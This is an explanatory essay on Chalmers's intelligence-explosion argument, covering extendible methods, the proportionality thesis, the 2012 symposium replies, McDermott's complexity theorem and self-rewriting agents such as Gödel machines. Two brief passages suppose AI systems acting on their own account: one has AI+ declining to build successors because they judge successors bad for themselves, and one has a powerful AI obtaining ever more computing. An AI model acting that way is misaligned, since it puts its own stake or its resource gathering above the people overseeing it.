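# Do smarter systems design proportionally smarter successors? The objections to Chalmers's proportionality thesis

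## Chalmers's argument and the two assumptions under dispute

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise to superintelligence, in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the case for it in numbered premises, reasoning from human-level artificial intelligence (AI), through systems more intelligent than any human, to systems very far beyond that. His argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that people will create human-level AI by a method they can easily improve. The second, which he called the proportionality thesis, is that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to create intelligence.

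If the methods are hard to improve, progress could stall at about the human level. If the proportionality thesis is false, machines might keep designing better machines for a long time without ever becoming much more intelligent.

Writers often call the explosion "the singularity", a term that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced in 1983. Some people use it for any technological change too fast to predict, and others use it only for a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers uses it for the explosion itself, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

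### Good's argument

The reasoning goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

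His paper was largely about the brain, because he thought that designing the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the brain, thought, or both. He said little about what would happen after that. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

Chalmers begins by supposing that people design a machine more intelligent than themselves. The machine is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any they can design. Since the machine is itself one that people can design, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor and to each one after that. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

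This gives a series that always rises, but Good offered no argument about how much. A machine might design a slightly better successor, which then designs one that improves on it by only half as much. Every step of the reasoning would hold, but there would be no explosion. Chalmers introduces the proportionality thesis to close this gap.

### The three premises

Chalmers wanted an argument in which a sceptic would have to point to the step that fails. He begins by defining three levels.

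- **AI** is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The definitions presuppose that one can measure intelligence and compare it across very different systems. Chalmers knows that many researchers doubt this, and later in the paper he restates the argument without referring to intelligence, using any cognitive capacity whose growth leads to its own further growth. He stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour, so that someone who thinks a machine could never truly understand anything can still accept the argument. He also stipulates that a system does not become more intelligent merely by running faster.

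The argument then runs as follows.

1. The equivalence premise: there will be AI within centuries, absent defeaters.
2. The extension premise: if there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades of it, absent defeaters.
3. The amplification premise: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades of that, absent defeaters.

It follows that there will be AI++ within centuries, give or take, unless a defeater intervenes. (Defeaters are things such as disasters, or a decision to stop.)

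Chalmers kept the time limits deliberately loose. He used "before long" in the first premise to mean within centuries, and "soon after" in the other two to mean within decades, so that the premises would be easier to accept. He thought "soon after" could also reasonably mean "within years". Other advocates had been much bolder about the first step or the whole process. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030. In 2010 Chalmers said that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put its chance of arriving before 2100 at somewhere over one half. He thought software was the main bottleneck, so he gave little weight to forecasts that extrapolate hardware speed.

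Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster.

The extension premise relies on the idea of an extendible method, a method of creating AI that designers can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If people reach AI by such a method, they need only improve the method a little to reach AI+.

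The amplification premise rests on the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption in his case for the premise and says denying it is perhaps an opponent's most promising strategy.

The extension premise requires only that designers build systems more intelligent than the most intelligent humans, which may be a small step. The increase required by the amplification premise is much larger, comparable to the difference between a mouse and a person, and it would take many generations of machines about which nobody in 2010 had any direct evidence.

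### Defeaters

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the phrase "absent defeaters." He defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. This definition is narrow enough to keep the argument from being trivial. If a defeater were anything that prevents an intelligence explosion, Chalmers would be claiming only that an explosion will happen unless something prevents it.

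Chalmers distinguishes situational defeaters from motivational ones. Situational defeaters include a nuclear war that sets technology back by generations and a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters include disinclination, where nobody with the capacity wants to use it, and active prevention by legal, financial or military means. Machines as well as people could have these motives, since AI+ systems might refuse to create successors because their designers made them that way or because they worked out that successors would be bad for them.

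The definition determines what counts as an objection. A war that stopped all research would not refute Chalmers's conclusion, because he does not claim that no war will occur. But the amplification premise is false if AI+ systems exist, want better successors, and have the resources to build them, yet cannot design any that are significantly better. Diminishing returns and limits on intelligence would be reasons for this kind of failure. Chalmers calls them structural obstacles and distinguishes them from defeaters.

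Chalmers admits that the line is blurry when a system lacks the energy or the computers to build its successor. One can say either that it has the capacity but cannot use it, or that it never had the capacity. He thinks this matters little for his purposes. He expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, though he notes that most feedback loops in nature lose momentum for lack of resources.

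Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely obstacle to an explosion, though he is far from sure that there will be any. When he asked cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point about this, their consensus was that the government would not try to prevent AI or AI+, because that would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Chalmers grants that a single AI+ with a strong desire to create greater AI+ would be enough to overcome everybody else's reluctance if it is the first AI+ to exist. If others come before it, they may be able to stop it.

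### The 2012 symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published Chalmers's article, devoted two special issues to responses in 2012. The guest editor, Uziel Awret, writes in *Introduction* (2012) that the plan began at a party at the end of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where Chalmers had given a talk on the subject. Philosophers and AI researchers wrote most of the twenty-six commentaries, but the contributors also included an economist, a physicist, a neuroscientist, a psychiatrist and two writers.

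Chalmers answered them in the same year. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, counted about four commentaries that wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that an explosion is likely: those of Marcus Hutter, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Frank Tipler. Another eleven or so leaned that way or at least discussed the possibility with sympathy. Three were mildly sceptical, and about seven were sceptical without reservation: those of Igor Aleksander, Selmer Bringsjord, Susan Greenfield, Francis Heylighen, Drew McDermott, Chris Nunn and Arkady Plotnitsky. (That makes twenty-five. The one left over is by the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote on consciousness.)

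The count roughly reflects opinion, but it is a poor measure of how hard anyone tested the argument. Chalmers reckons that only about twelve of the articles were mainly about whether there will be an explosion, or AI at all. The rest discussed consciousness, personal identity, how to bring about a good outcome, or links to other fields. In *The Singularity*, for instance, Steinhart (2012) explored connections with metaphysics and the philosophy of religion. Chalmers says that only three of the seven wholehearted sceptics, Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky, engaged with his arguments in detail.

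Much of the criticism concerned the equivalence premise. Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist, suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate, and evolution too complex to repeat, in the time allowed. Greenfield worried that AI would leave out understanding, Heylighen that it would leave out embodiment, and Nunn that it would leave out culture. Chalmers replied that his argument excludes none of these, and that designers can give an AI a body and a society if it needs them. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who were broadly sympathetic, examined a subtler worry about the argument from evolution. Intelligence may have evolved only by extraordinary luck, and we would not notice, because observers exist only on planets where it did evolve. Chalmers took this seriously enough to give that argument a secondary role.

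Bringsjord objected to a later step in the argument. He argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computing machine can never create one of a fundamentally more powerful class, so no sequence starting from ordinary AI could reach AI++. Chalmers answered that intelligence and computational class are different things. If human beings are ordinary computing machines, then so are mice, and the whole range from mouse to Einstein fits inside a single class. Bringsjord had given no reason to think that the range stops at Einstein. The exchange concerns whether a barrier between kinds of machine prevents them from reaching AI++, and has no bearing on whether gains in intelligence keep their size from one generation to the next.

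The mild sceptics mostly did not dispute the premises. Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence devised by humans will be centred on humans. Jesse Prinz expected a catastrophe to come first, which is a defeater and so does not contradict the conclusion. Robin Hanson, an economist, complained that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since cultural development and the existing rise in average IQ scores, about three points a decade, would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. But the conclusion includes time limits, and three points a decade comes to only 90 points in 300 years, which Chalmers observes might yield people at the level of AI+ but nothing like AI++.

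### McDermott and Hutter

Two of the AI researchers came closest to addressing the disputed assumptions, and they took opposing positions. Both had commented on Chalmers's article before he published it.

Drew McDermott argued against the extension and amplification steps. According to Awret, he doubted that any of Chalmers's proposed methods for creating AI is extendible. According to Chalmers, McDermott held that the argument for the amplification premise fails and that there is little reason to think AI++ is possible, because successive improvements can keep shrinking and so approach a limit. Chalmers also reports that McDermott allowed that there could be AI+, and thought it would be surprising if the least intelligence needed for civilisation were also the most that is possible.

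The account of McDermott's position here and below comes secondhand from Chalmers, Awret, and Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who answered him in their chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Muehlhauser and Salamon say that the journal printed a faulty draft of McDermott's commentary after a misunderstanding between him and the editors, and they recommend a corrected version. It is not established which version Chalmers answered. If McDermott seems to have made a plain mistake in Chalmers's reply, the mistake may therefore come from a draft that McDermott did not mean to publish.

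In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter (2012) says that he essentially agrees with all of Chalmers's statements and analysis, and he adopts most of the conclusions without repeating the arguments. He also agrees that disinclination is the most likely defeater, though not a very likely one. He points out that technology and market forces are hard to resist politically, and gives the drawn-out negotiations over climate change as an example.

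Chalmers argues without defining intelligence, which Hutter thinks leaves it unclear what exactly would explode. Hutter distinguishes rapid growth in computing power from rapid growth in intelligence, and asks whether intelligence might have an upper bound. He finds it plausible that minds could be much more intelligent than ours, but is unsure whether the result would deserve to be called an intelligence explosion. In *Hutter on Singularity*, Robin Hanson took him to be unsure whether anything can be much more intelligent than a human, as opposed to just thinking faster. So Hutter, whom Chalmers counted among four wholehearted supporters, had doubts about intelligence itself, the quantity that the proportionality thesis is about.

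In his reply to McDermott, Chalmers called it "a mild disappointment" that none of the symposium's commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis and the structure of intelligence space (the range of possible intelligent systems, pictured as a landscape that designers search). He was inclined to think that the success of his arguments might depend largely on those issues.

The complaint is fair if one stresses the word "focused", but several commentators did touch on the matter. McDermott's shrinking series is a case of diminishing returns, as Chalmers recognised. Hutter asked about an upper bound, which concerns the structure of intelligence space, though he did not connect it with the capacity to design successors. Awret credits Aleksander with the argument that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity, which directly challenges the thesis. Chalmers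 leaves this argument out of his summary of Aleksander, mentioning only the claims that human-level AI is far off and that designing anything more intelligent than a human requires complete self-knowledge.

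## Can the methods that produce AI be improved further?

Chalmers supports the extension premise with a three-step argument. He observes that every computational product so far has become obsolete soon after it appeared, because technology advanced, and he expects the same to happen to the first human-level AI.

1. If there is AI, people will produce it by an extendible method.
2. If people produce AI by an extendible method, they will soon afterwards have the capacity to extend the method.
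3. Extending the method that produces an AI will yield an AI+.

The extension premise follows from these three steps.

Chalmers defines an extendible method as one that is easy to improve and that yields more intelligent systems when improved. He says that the second and third steps follow at once from this definition, and concludes that only the first is open to question.

This argument has a small gap. If the first AI is about as intelligent as an average human, a slightly better method would produce a system slightly above average but still well short of the most intelligent human, whom an AI+ must surpass. The third step is true by definition only if "extendible" means that people can easily improve the method enough to produce an AI more intelligent than any human. The argument works on that reading, but its first step becomes a claim about how far the method can be improved, as well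 as whether it can be improved at all.

### Chalmers's examples

Not every way of making a human-level intelligence is extendible. The standard way at present is biological reproduction, and Chalmers remarks that better sex would not make the babies geniuses. (Genetic engineering might change that.)

Brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, has a similar problem. Early emulations might be crude, and better ones would be more intelligent. But once the copy behaves like the original, adding more detail does not make it more intelligent. Chalmers therefore says that emulation alone will not suffice for AI+.

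Chalmers thinks three other methods probably are extendible. The first is direct programming, where people write the AI from scratch, perhaps with a database of world knowledge. Almost every existing program could be improved in several respects, so this one probably could be too. The second is machine learning, where people build an initial system and a learning algorithm, and the system becomes intelligent through exposure to the right environment. People could improve the algorithm or extend the training. The third is artificial evolution, which breeds a population of programs through variation and selection. People could improve the evolutionary algorithm or run it for longer.

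All three arguments are brief and rely on the general experience that software gets better. Much of that improvement is irrelevant here, because a new version of a program may just have fewer faults, have more features or run faster, and Chalmers does not count greater speed as a gain in intelligence.

Chalmers's own account of the history of AI also gives some reason to doubt the extension premise. He describes a long series of optimistic predictions by the pioneers of different methods, including direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution, each followed by disappointment. He draws a lesson from this only for the equivalence premise. But when a method starts well and then stalls, its users have found that they could not easily extend it, so the same history counts against the extension premise. Chalmers could answer that the extension premise assumes that AI already exists.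 In that case, some method would have reached human level, which none of the stalled ones did, and that record would make it a better candidate for further progress.

### When the first method does not extend

Brain emulation is a bigger problem for Chalmers than biological reproduction, because it is his main support for the equivalence premise. His best argument that there will be AI therefore relies on a method that, by his own account, does not clearly lead to AI+.

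As a fallback, Chalmers argues that the first method need not be extendible if it soon leads to another method that is. He suggests several ways emulation could help. Emulated brains running on fast hardware, or in large clusters, might reach AI+ much sooner than people could without them. People might modify the emulations to make them more intelligent. They might also use the emulations to learn how cognition works in general, then apply that knowledge to a different kind of system. Chalmers adds that if AI is possible at all, learning or evolution should be able to produce it.

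The fallback is reasonable, but it replaces a claim about an existing method with a prediction that people will discover another. Fast emulated researchers would shorten the search but would not guarantee that it succeeds. Modifying emulations looks like the most promising suggestion, because researchers could copy, alter and test a working intelligence and discard the changes that made it worse.

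Chalmers also describes enhancing human brains as a route to AI+ that bypasses the extension premise. People might do this with drugs, genes, surgery, education or implants, or by surrounding the brain with a sophisticated environment that becomes part of how it thinks. He fixes the standard for human intelligence at its present level and counts a brain with nonbiological cognitive parts as artificial, so a person with good enough implants would be an AI+. But he thinks enhancement that keeps a biological core would be at best a first stage, because biological processing is slow and the brain's architecture may limit what it can do.

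### McDermott's objections to particular methods

Drew McDermott had doubts about direct programming, machine learning, artificial evolution and hardware. Awret gives McDermott's reason only for hardware, where he saw no "smooth manifold". The phrase comes from geometry and here suggests a space of designs in which engineers can always improve a design slightly by making a small change. McDermott thought that hardware advances through discontinuous, unpredictable breakthroughs, so nobody can guarantee the next one.

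Chalmers can concede much of this, since his three examples are all kinds of software. But hardware matters to them too, because training a system for longer or breeding more generations of programs takes more computing power. His observation about obsolete products also owes a good deal to the steady improvement of hardware.

The same worry could apply to software, since learning algorithms may also improve through rare ideas that nobody can schedule. Machine learning would then be improvable, but not easily, so it would not meet the definition of an extendible method. AI+ might still come, but there would be no reason to expect it soon. Chalmers allows decades for the step from AI to AI+, which could be long enough for a handful of unpredictable breakthroughs. The objection is much stronger against people who expect the step to take months.

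On artificial evolution, Awret suggests comparing McDermott's arguments with those of Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who asked whether evolution produced human intelligence only by great luck. If so, AI would be harder to produce by artificial evolution. This is less clearly a problem for the extension premise, which assumes that AI already exists, unless every further gain would need similar luck.

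### Schmidhuber's self-rewriting machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber expected an intelligence explosion but, according to Awret, agreed with McDermott that direct programming may not be extendible. This does little to weaken Chalmers's argument, because he already doubted that direct programming would be the successful route to AI.

Schmidhuber remained confident because he had in mind a program that does the extending itself. In 2003, Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. The program begins with a component that searches for mathematical proofs. This component contains axioms describing the hardware, the goal by which the program measures usefulness, and the whole of the initial code, including the proof searcher. When the searcher finds a proof that a particular rewrite would be useful, the program carries it out. (The name refers to the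 logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formulas that refer to themselves.)

A program that accepts any small improvement may reach a local maximum, a point from which every small change makes it worse although much better designs exist elsewhere. The Gödel machine is designed to avoid this. It must prove that a rewrite is an improvement and also that making it now is better than continuing to search for a different one. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, with no local maxima. The guarantee covers only what the machine can prove, so it may miss useful changes whose usefulness has no proof.

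In his commentary, Schmidhuber said that people should stop discussing the singularity so abstractly, because AI research had nearly reached it and his machines were well on the way. Chalmers replied that he lacked the expertise to assess the argument fully, but that experience suggests some caution when AI researchers make bold claims for their own frameworks. He also hesitated because implementation lagged so far behind the theory. He wanted to see evidence that a version capable of producing an intelligence explosion was likely to be practical within a century.

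Chalmers had already mentioned Gödel machines in the original article, as a theoretical example of how a series of self-improving systems could in principle begin below the human level. If such a system worked, nobody would need to build AI first and then extend the method, since the system would pass through AI and AI+ by itself. But he thought there were large practical obstacles.

His caution was justified, because a method that can be improved in principle is not necessarily easy for people to improve, and a machine that needs a proof before each change may wait a very long time.

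### How much extension is enough?

McDermott also had a general objection, which does not depend on the details of any method. By Chalmers's account, he held that the amplification premise relies on extendible methods and that no method is extendible without limits. (He had an argument from computational complexity for this as well.)

Chalmers replied that McDermott had misunderstood the role of extendible methods. He uses them only to support the extension premise, which covers the step from AI to AI+, and there "small finite extendibility is enough". His case for the amplification premise rests instead on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers does not expect any single method to lead from AI to AI++, because he thinks more intelligent systems will keep inventing better methods.

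This answers McDermott's objection. The definition of an extendible method doesn't require that it can be improved forever, and a series of methods can go further than any one of them. But the series continues only if each generation of systems can find the next method. Whether it can depends on how design capacity grows with intelligence, so a version of McDermott's doubt still applies to the proportionality thesis.

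The reply also leaves the extension premise less secure than it may seem. Chalmers needs methods that can be extended far enough to surpass the most intelligent human, and even if the required extension is finite, it does not follow that any actual method can be extended that far. He does think the distance is short, and elsewhere describes the gap in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average human as relatively small, although Turing's abilities led to the computer. But a gap that is small on a scale that includes mice can still be too wide for a particular method.

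Brain emulation shows how a method could stop producing progress at the human level. Researchers might improve their emulations for years and get steadily more intelligent systems, but even a perfect emulation of the most intelligent person alive would only equal that person, and AI+ has to be more intelligent. Machine learning might have a similar limit if the system learns only to imitate what people do. Steady progress up to the human level is therefore weak evidence of progress beyond it, unless one knows why the method was working.

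These two limits fall at the human level because the method copies humans. The limit of a method that copies nobody, if it has one, could lie anywhere, and it would be a coincidence if it lay in the narrow band between the average human and the best one. Chalmers similarly finds little initial plausibility in the possible objection that our ability to create intelligence happens to run out at exactly the human level. He later calls this possibility "failure of takeoff" and answers it by pointing back to his arguments for AI and AI+. That adds nothing new, since the argument for AI+ is the one at issue. The appeal to coincidence is a better argument, and a fairly good one.

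There is also some direct evidence, though only from narrow tasks. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) cites earlier work on chess and Go in which programs reached superhuman performance by playing against themselves. Winning can be measured without comparing a program's moves to those of human players, so human skill did not limit the programs. A similar standard for general intelligence is harder to find.

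McDermott allowed that there could be AI+, so he could not easily insist on a ceiling at the human level. He could still deny that the methods people actually use will produce AI+ soon.

### A method that people have extended

Coding agents are a recent example of a method that people improved after it first worked. A coding agent consists of a language model, produced by machine learning, and ordinary code that gives the model tools and a way of working. Zhang and colleagues built one that rewrites this surrounding code. They took the idea from Schmidhuber but dropped his requirement that each change be proven beneficial, because they consider this impossible in practice for most changes. Their system instead tests each change by scoring the resulting agent on programming tasks. It also keeps an archive of earlier agents, including mediocre ones, so that the search does not get stuck at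 a local maximum.

Over 80 rounds, with the language models themselves unchanged, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which tests changes to existing software. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Other researchers then improved the method. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by its descendants. Both systems based each change on a single attempt at a single task, usually a failed one. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) added comparisons between one agent's attempts at different tasks and between different agents' attempts at the same task. Their system raised the Polyglot score of an agent built on one fixed language model from 50.8% to 93.3%. When they transferred the improved code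 to another model, the resulting agent scored 96.9%.

So people did extend a working method, in little more than a year. The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because the two Polyglot results come from different language models and the second agent started with a higher score than the first one finished with. The later study includes a fairer test, in which Liu and colleagues found consistent gains over methods that learn from one attempt at a time. They say this is because comparisons narrow down the possible faults, without making the system that edits the code any stronger.

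The example concerns one skill, and the language model stayed the same throughout each run. It also cannot show whether the method extends beyond the best human programmers, because scores on the test stop at 100%. A system slightly better than a good programmer could get the same score as one far better than the best.

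## Does computational complexity rule out extendible methods?

McDermott (2012) also tried to prove, in *Theorem (informal statement)*, that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. If they are right and the theorem covers the methods Chalmers had in mind, his argument for the extension premise fails.

### P, NP and NP-complete problems

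Computational complexity theory studies how the time and other resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. Suppose a host must choose guests from n people, following rules such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol". Each person is either in or out, so there are 2ⁿ possible guest lists. Ten people give 1,024 lists, which a computer can check in an instant. Three hundred people give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ lists, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But it is easy to check whether any one list obeys the rules. Computer scientists call this a satisfiability problem.

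P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that a computer could quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

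The NP-complete problems are the hardest ones in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP, which would prove that P = NP. The guest-list problem, Sudoku and the travelling salesman problem (finding a short route through a set of cities) are all NP-complete.

These definitions describe how running time grows, so they can mislead about actual running times. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the example of an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, which counts as polynomial but in practice would be far slower than an exponential one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps. The definitions also concern the worst case, so an algorithm that solves almost every guest-list problem quickly but takes exponential time on a few does not put the problem in P.

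### McDermott's theorem

The theorem rests on McDermott's formal definition of an extendible method, which Muehlhauser and Salamon describe. Such a method produces a series of programs, each an improvement on the last. Each program must be able to solve, in polynomial time, all the solvable problems of a certain size in an NP-complete class, and that size must grow polynomially with the number of improvements. For example, the tenth program might solve every solvable guest-list problem with up to 100 people, and the twentieth every one with up to 400.

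They do not give the proof, but it is not hard to reconstruct. Suppose such a method exists and each improvement takes only polynomial time, which is a natural way to make "easily" precise.

1. Take any guest-list problem, with n people.
2. Apply the method until it produces a program that handles problems of size n. In the example this takes about √n improvements.
3. Run that program. If an acceptable list exists, the program will find one within a known, polynomial time. If the time runs out and the program has found nothing, there is no acceptable list.

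The whole procedure takes polynomial time, since it consists of a polynomial number of quick improvements and one quick run. It solves an NP-complete problem, so P = NP. Conversely, if P ≠ NP, no method satisfies McDermott's definition. (Some copies of Muehlhauser and Salamon's text have lost the stroke through the equals sign, which reverses the condition.)

The argument depends on the assumption that improvements are quick. For any fixed problem size, a program can answer quickly by looking up the answer in a table of every possible problem of that size, but nobody could build the table for problems involving 300 people.

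### The rebuttal

Muehlhauser and Salamon agree that P is probably different from NP, and do not dispute the proof. They object that an intelligence explosion needs a different kind of extendible method from McDermott's. A program only has to improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, and it can do that without efficiently solving every instance of an NP-complete problem.

This seems clearly right, because human beings don't meet McDermott's standard themselves. Aaronson points out that finding the prime factors of a large number is a problem in NP, so if people could solve NP-complete problems efficiently, they should be able to factor enormous numbers. In fact, people are worse at factoring than computers. Mice are presumably no better. Evolution therefore got from something like a mouse to a human being without producing an efficient solver of NP-complete problems, and Chalmers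 defines AI++ by a gap of that size.

Muehlhauser said in an online discussion that he had sent McDermott the rebuttal and that McDermott agreed with it. Asked whether it answered all of McDermott's commentary, Muehlhauser said it did not, but that he thought Chalmers's own reply was adequate. The questioner was referring to McDermott's complaint that Chalmers never shows existing methods to be "extendible enough". That complaint does not involve P and NP, so the theorem's failure does not refute it.

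### Hard problems in practice

Other writers make a looser argument from complexity. They argue that most of the problems an intelligent system has to solve are computationally hard, so even a very powerful AI could do only slightly better than people. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen breaks this argument into its premises and disputes nearly all of them.

Branwen mainly argues that the theorems concern algorithms that must solve every case exactly, which practical work seldom requires. People have found exact solutions to travelling salesman problems with as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

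Large satisfiability problems can also be easy to solve, even though trying every combination is hopeless with 300 variables. Branwen quotes a 2012 paper by the planning researcher Jussi Rintanen, whose program turned a planning task into a satisfiability problem with almost 20 million yes-or-no variables. It found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to undo a choice.

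Mathematics provides a more striking case. According to Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, made with the help of the company's AI model Claude. Mathematicians had been looking for a proof since 1859. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is an NP-complete problem, which might be expected to keep machines from doing much better than mathematicians, but the difficulty of the general problem did not prevent AI from helping to find this proof.

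Branwen also notes that complexity classes ignore the speed of the hardware and the quality of the code, so two systems may face the same growth in difficulty and still perform very differently. How much better hardware or code helps depends on how fast the difficulty grows. If a problem of size n takes n² steps, a machine a thousand times faster can handle problems about 32 times as large in the same time. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the faster machine can increase n by only about ten.

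Even where an AI's advantage is small, Branwen argues, the consequences can be large. By the ratings of 2016, the chess program Komodo would be expected to score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Over a match of five games its chance of winning rises to about 99.8%. (The calculation treats the expected score as a chance of winning and ignores draws.)

This is a good reply to someone who says that AI will not matter much because hard problems will limit it. It helps Chalmers less, because his conclusion is about how intelligent the systems will be. A program can win almost every match by choosing slightly better moves, without being as far above its opponent in intelligence as a human is above a mouse.

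### When the hard problem is design

Complexity would be a more serious obstacle if designing intelligent systems were itself an intractable search. Aaronson mentions a suggestion by the mathematician Gil Kalai that an efficient program that converses as well as a person might exist but take exponential resources to find. People might then never be able to write it. The same could be true of AI+, even if people had already built AI.

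Nobody has shown that the search for better designs is like this. P ≠ NP would not imply it, because designers need to find only one good design, not solve the worst cases of a general problem. Evolution found a design for human-level intelligence, which is some evidence against the worry at that level, though perhaps it did so by luck. There is no such evidence for AI+, so Kalai's possibility remains a reason for some doubt about the extension premise.

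The writer Ramez Naam, whose argument Branwen discusses, said that if the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of that intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. He seems to have divided the square root of 2, about 1.4, by 2. But by that rule, a team with an intelligence of 1 could only have designed a system with an intelligence of 1, which contradicts Naam's assumption that the team built an AI twice as intelligent as itself.

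A later version avoids this mistake by assuming that a system of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. If the difficulty a system can handle in a fixed time is proportional to its intelligence, each successor's intelligence is twice the square root of its designer's. The series runs 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 and so on, approaching 4, so intelligence increases at every step but does not explode.

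Branwen replies that an AI can always copy itself, so its successors need not be less intelligent than it is, and that the series levels off only because Naam gives each generation the same amount of computing. If computing doubled whenever intelligence doubled, each system could, under the same rule, design a successor twice as intelligent as itself. This would require a rapidly growing supply of computers, which Branwen thinks a powerful AI could obtain.

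The square is Naam's assumption, and no theorem of complexity theory supports it. His model is really a challenge to the proportionality thesis. It describes one way design capacity might fail to keep up with intelligence, but gives little reason to believe that this happens.

### The mathematical results of 2026

In autumn 2026, AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory, though P versus NP was still open in early December. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that he believes P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, whether by a human or a machine. Basu and Sabin quote Aaronson, who is more hopeful, as feeling "in my bones" that a proof is not far off.

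McDermott's theorem assumes P ≠ NP, so a proof of that assumption would establish that no method is extendible in his sense. This would hardly affect the debate, because Muehlhauser and Salamon already assume P ≠ NP in their rebuttal. If someone proved that P = NP, the theorem would no longer rule out extendible methods. Such a proof might also make designing AI much easier, but only if it came with a fast algorithm. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that programs could work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP.

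The gap between theory and practice can be very wide. In October, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. But *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. No computer in the observable universe could write down a problem that large.

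The refutation did lower Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP, from 97% to 95%. Then in November both companies proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, a conjecture that researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP itself. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, raised his confidence to 96%.

The Unique Games Conjecture matters more here, because it limits approximation. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, with a version for the proof checker Lean. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for a whole range of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) to get even slightly closer to the best solution than a standard technique called semidefinite programming does.

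One of these problems is to divide a group of people between two rooms to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. The standard technique guarantees about 88% of the maximum. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee noticeably more, however intelligent its designer is.

So Branwen's appeal to approximation does not work for every problem. If designing intelligent systems involved the hard cases of such a problem, more intelligent designers would run into the same limit as less intelligent ones. But the limit applies only to guarantees that cover every case, and people can often do much better on the cases they meet, as with the route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest.

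### Bringsjord's argument

Unlike McDermott's theorem, which is about what machines can do quickly, Bringsjord's main argument is about what they can do at all. He argues that ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful class. According to Chalmers, Bringsjord labelled the ordinary class M2 and the more powerful one M3. An M3 machine could do things that no ordinary computer can do with any amount of time and memory, such as tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop.

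His secondary argument was that humans are at level M3 and AI is confined to M2, in which case AI could not even reach the human level.

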